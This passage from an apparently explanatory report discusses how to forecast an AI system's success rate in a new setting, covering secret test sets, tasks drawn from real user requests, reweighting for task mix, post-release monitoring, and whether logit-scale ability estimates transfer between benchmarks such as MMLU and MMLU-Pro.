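| 5 | 18% to 99% |
| 10 | 29% to 98% |
| 20 | 34% to 97% |
| No limit | 39% to 97% |

A standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale isn't extreme. Luettgau and colleagues estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 on that scale.

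Even the range from 39% to 97% may be too narrow for real use, because it is calculated as if the new setting came from the same collection. Benchmarks lean towards tasks that are easy to construct and grade, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* notes, and a law firm's work may include few such tasks.

### Secret tests, real traffic and monitoring

Keeping test data secret prevents leaks. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched AITE, a programme in which outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and NIST tests models on them in a closed environment. It began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video, and results from one model. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on these tests shouldn't be expected to match results on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets. The table above supports this warning, because if scores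 were spread as in that example, the predicted range for a fourth test, based on the first three, would be 3% to 99.8%.

Keeping test items secret also doesn't stop developers from optimising for the test. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, developers who never see an item can still train for the kind of items in the test, and they can learn a little about the hidden set from each published score. The Ladder algorithm addresses the second problem by publishing a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin.

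Another approach is to draw tasks from real use. Koc and colleagues started with 10.5 million requests people had made to personal AI assistants, grouped them by topic, and based their 100 tasks on descriptions of 233 of the largest groups. The tasks therefore cover common needs. But people who agree to share their requests may differ from other users, and the score weights every task equally, however common its topic.

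A small sample from the new setting is more useful for prediction than a huge old benchmark. Suppose the forecaster starts with the range of 39% to 97%, and the system then passes 12 of 20 tasks from the new setting. The 95% range for its success rate there would narrow to about 44% to 81%. With 60 passes in 100, the range would be 51% to 70%. But collecting and marking those tasks under realistic conditions is hard. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations to forecast rare failures, their largest error still came from differences between the simulation and the product.

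Forecasters can also model the shift explicitly. If the mix of tasks changes but the success rate on each type of task stays the same, they only need to reweight the results to match the new mix. For example, a system that passes 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones will pass 80% of the tasks on a benchmark where three quarters are short, but 60% at a company where three quarters are long.

If success rates may change, the forecaster needs evidence of how much. The altered coding tasks described earlier provide six comparisons, four from Chen and colleagues and two from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. On the logit scale, success rates fell by 0.3 to 0.9, with an average of 0.5. Suppose model A's success rate would fall similarly on unfamiliar tasks, by an amount with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 on that scale. Its 95% range then moves from 67–89% to 50–84%. Six comparisons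 on two benchmarks are limited evidence, especially if the alterations made some tasks harder. But using the original range assumes no drop, and success rates dropped in all six comparisons. A statistical model of such changes can also fail outside the data it is based on, as Zhang and colleagues' regressions did when they extrapolated to stronger models.

Monitoring after release lets a company observe real outcomes instead of relying on assumptions, and a forecast made beforehand makes those outcomes easier to interpret. Suppose A passes only 28 of the company's first 50 tasks. Under the benchmark forecast, the probability of 28 or fewer passes was 0.7%, so the company has good reason to think that its tasks differ from the benchmark's. Monitoring has limits, and NIST published a report on its challenges in March 2026. Companies often don't record whether an AI system's work was correct.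 Monitoring may also come too late for a severe failure, because the company first observes the failure after the harm has happened.

### Do parameter estimates hold up better?

An ordinary confidence interval for A's accuracy, 80% ± 11 points, describes the success rate on the benchmark's kind of task. A reader who applies it to the company's code must assume, as in the forecast, that θ′ equals θ. NIST's generalized accuracy covers a wider universe of similar questions, but whether that includes the company's tasks depends on which questions count as similar.

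As Gelman argued, parameters can carry over to new settings, and an ability estimate is meant to do so even when the new test is harder. Costa's audit includes a small test of this, using six models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale, the differences between models were about the same size on both tests (a slope of 0.98), so a single number for the change in difficulty could roughly convert one score into the other. In percentage points, the slope was 1.31. This favours the logit scale, which is closer to a scale of ability, but with only six models the 95% interval for its slope was wide, from 0.79 to 1.16.

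METR's time horizon did less well in the same audit. Costa compared seven systems' horizons on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's tasks and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If one system's horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it would be about 2.3 times as long as the other's on version 1.1. The ratio between two systems' horizons therefore depended on the version of the tasks, even though METR designed both.

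Leaked answers can do more damage to an ability estimate than to a forecast for one benchmark. If a model has memorised the answers to hard items, item response theory will overestimate its ability, and that error will raise its predicted score on every other test on the same scale. An analyst would find the error by using the ability estimate to forecast scores on tests the model hasn't seen, and then running those tests.
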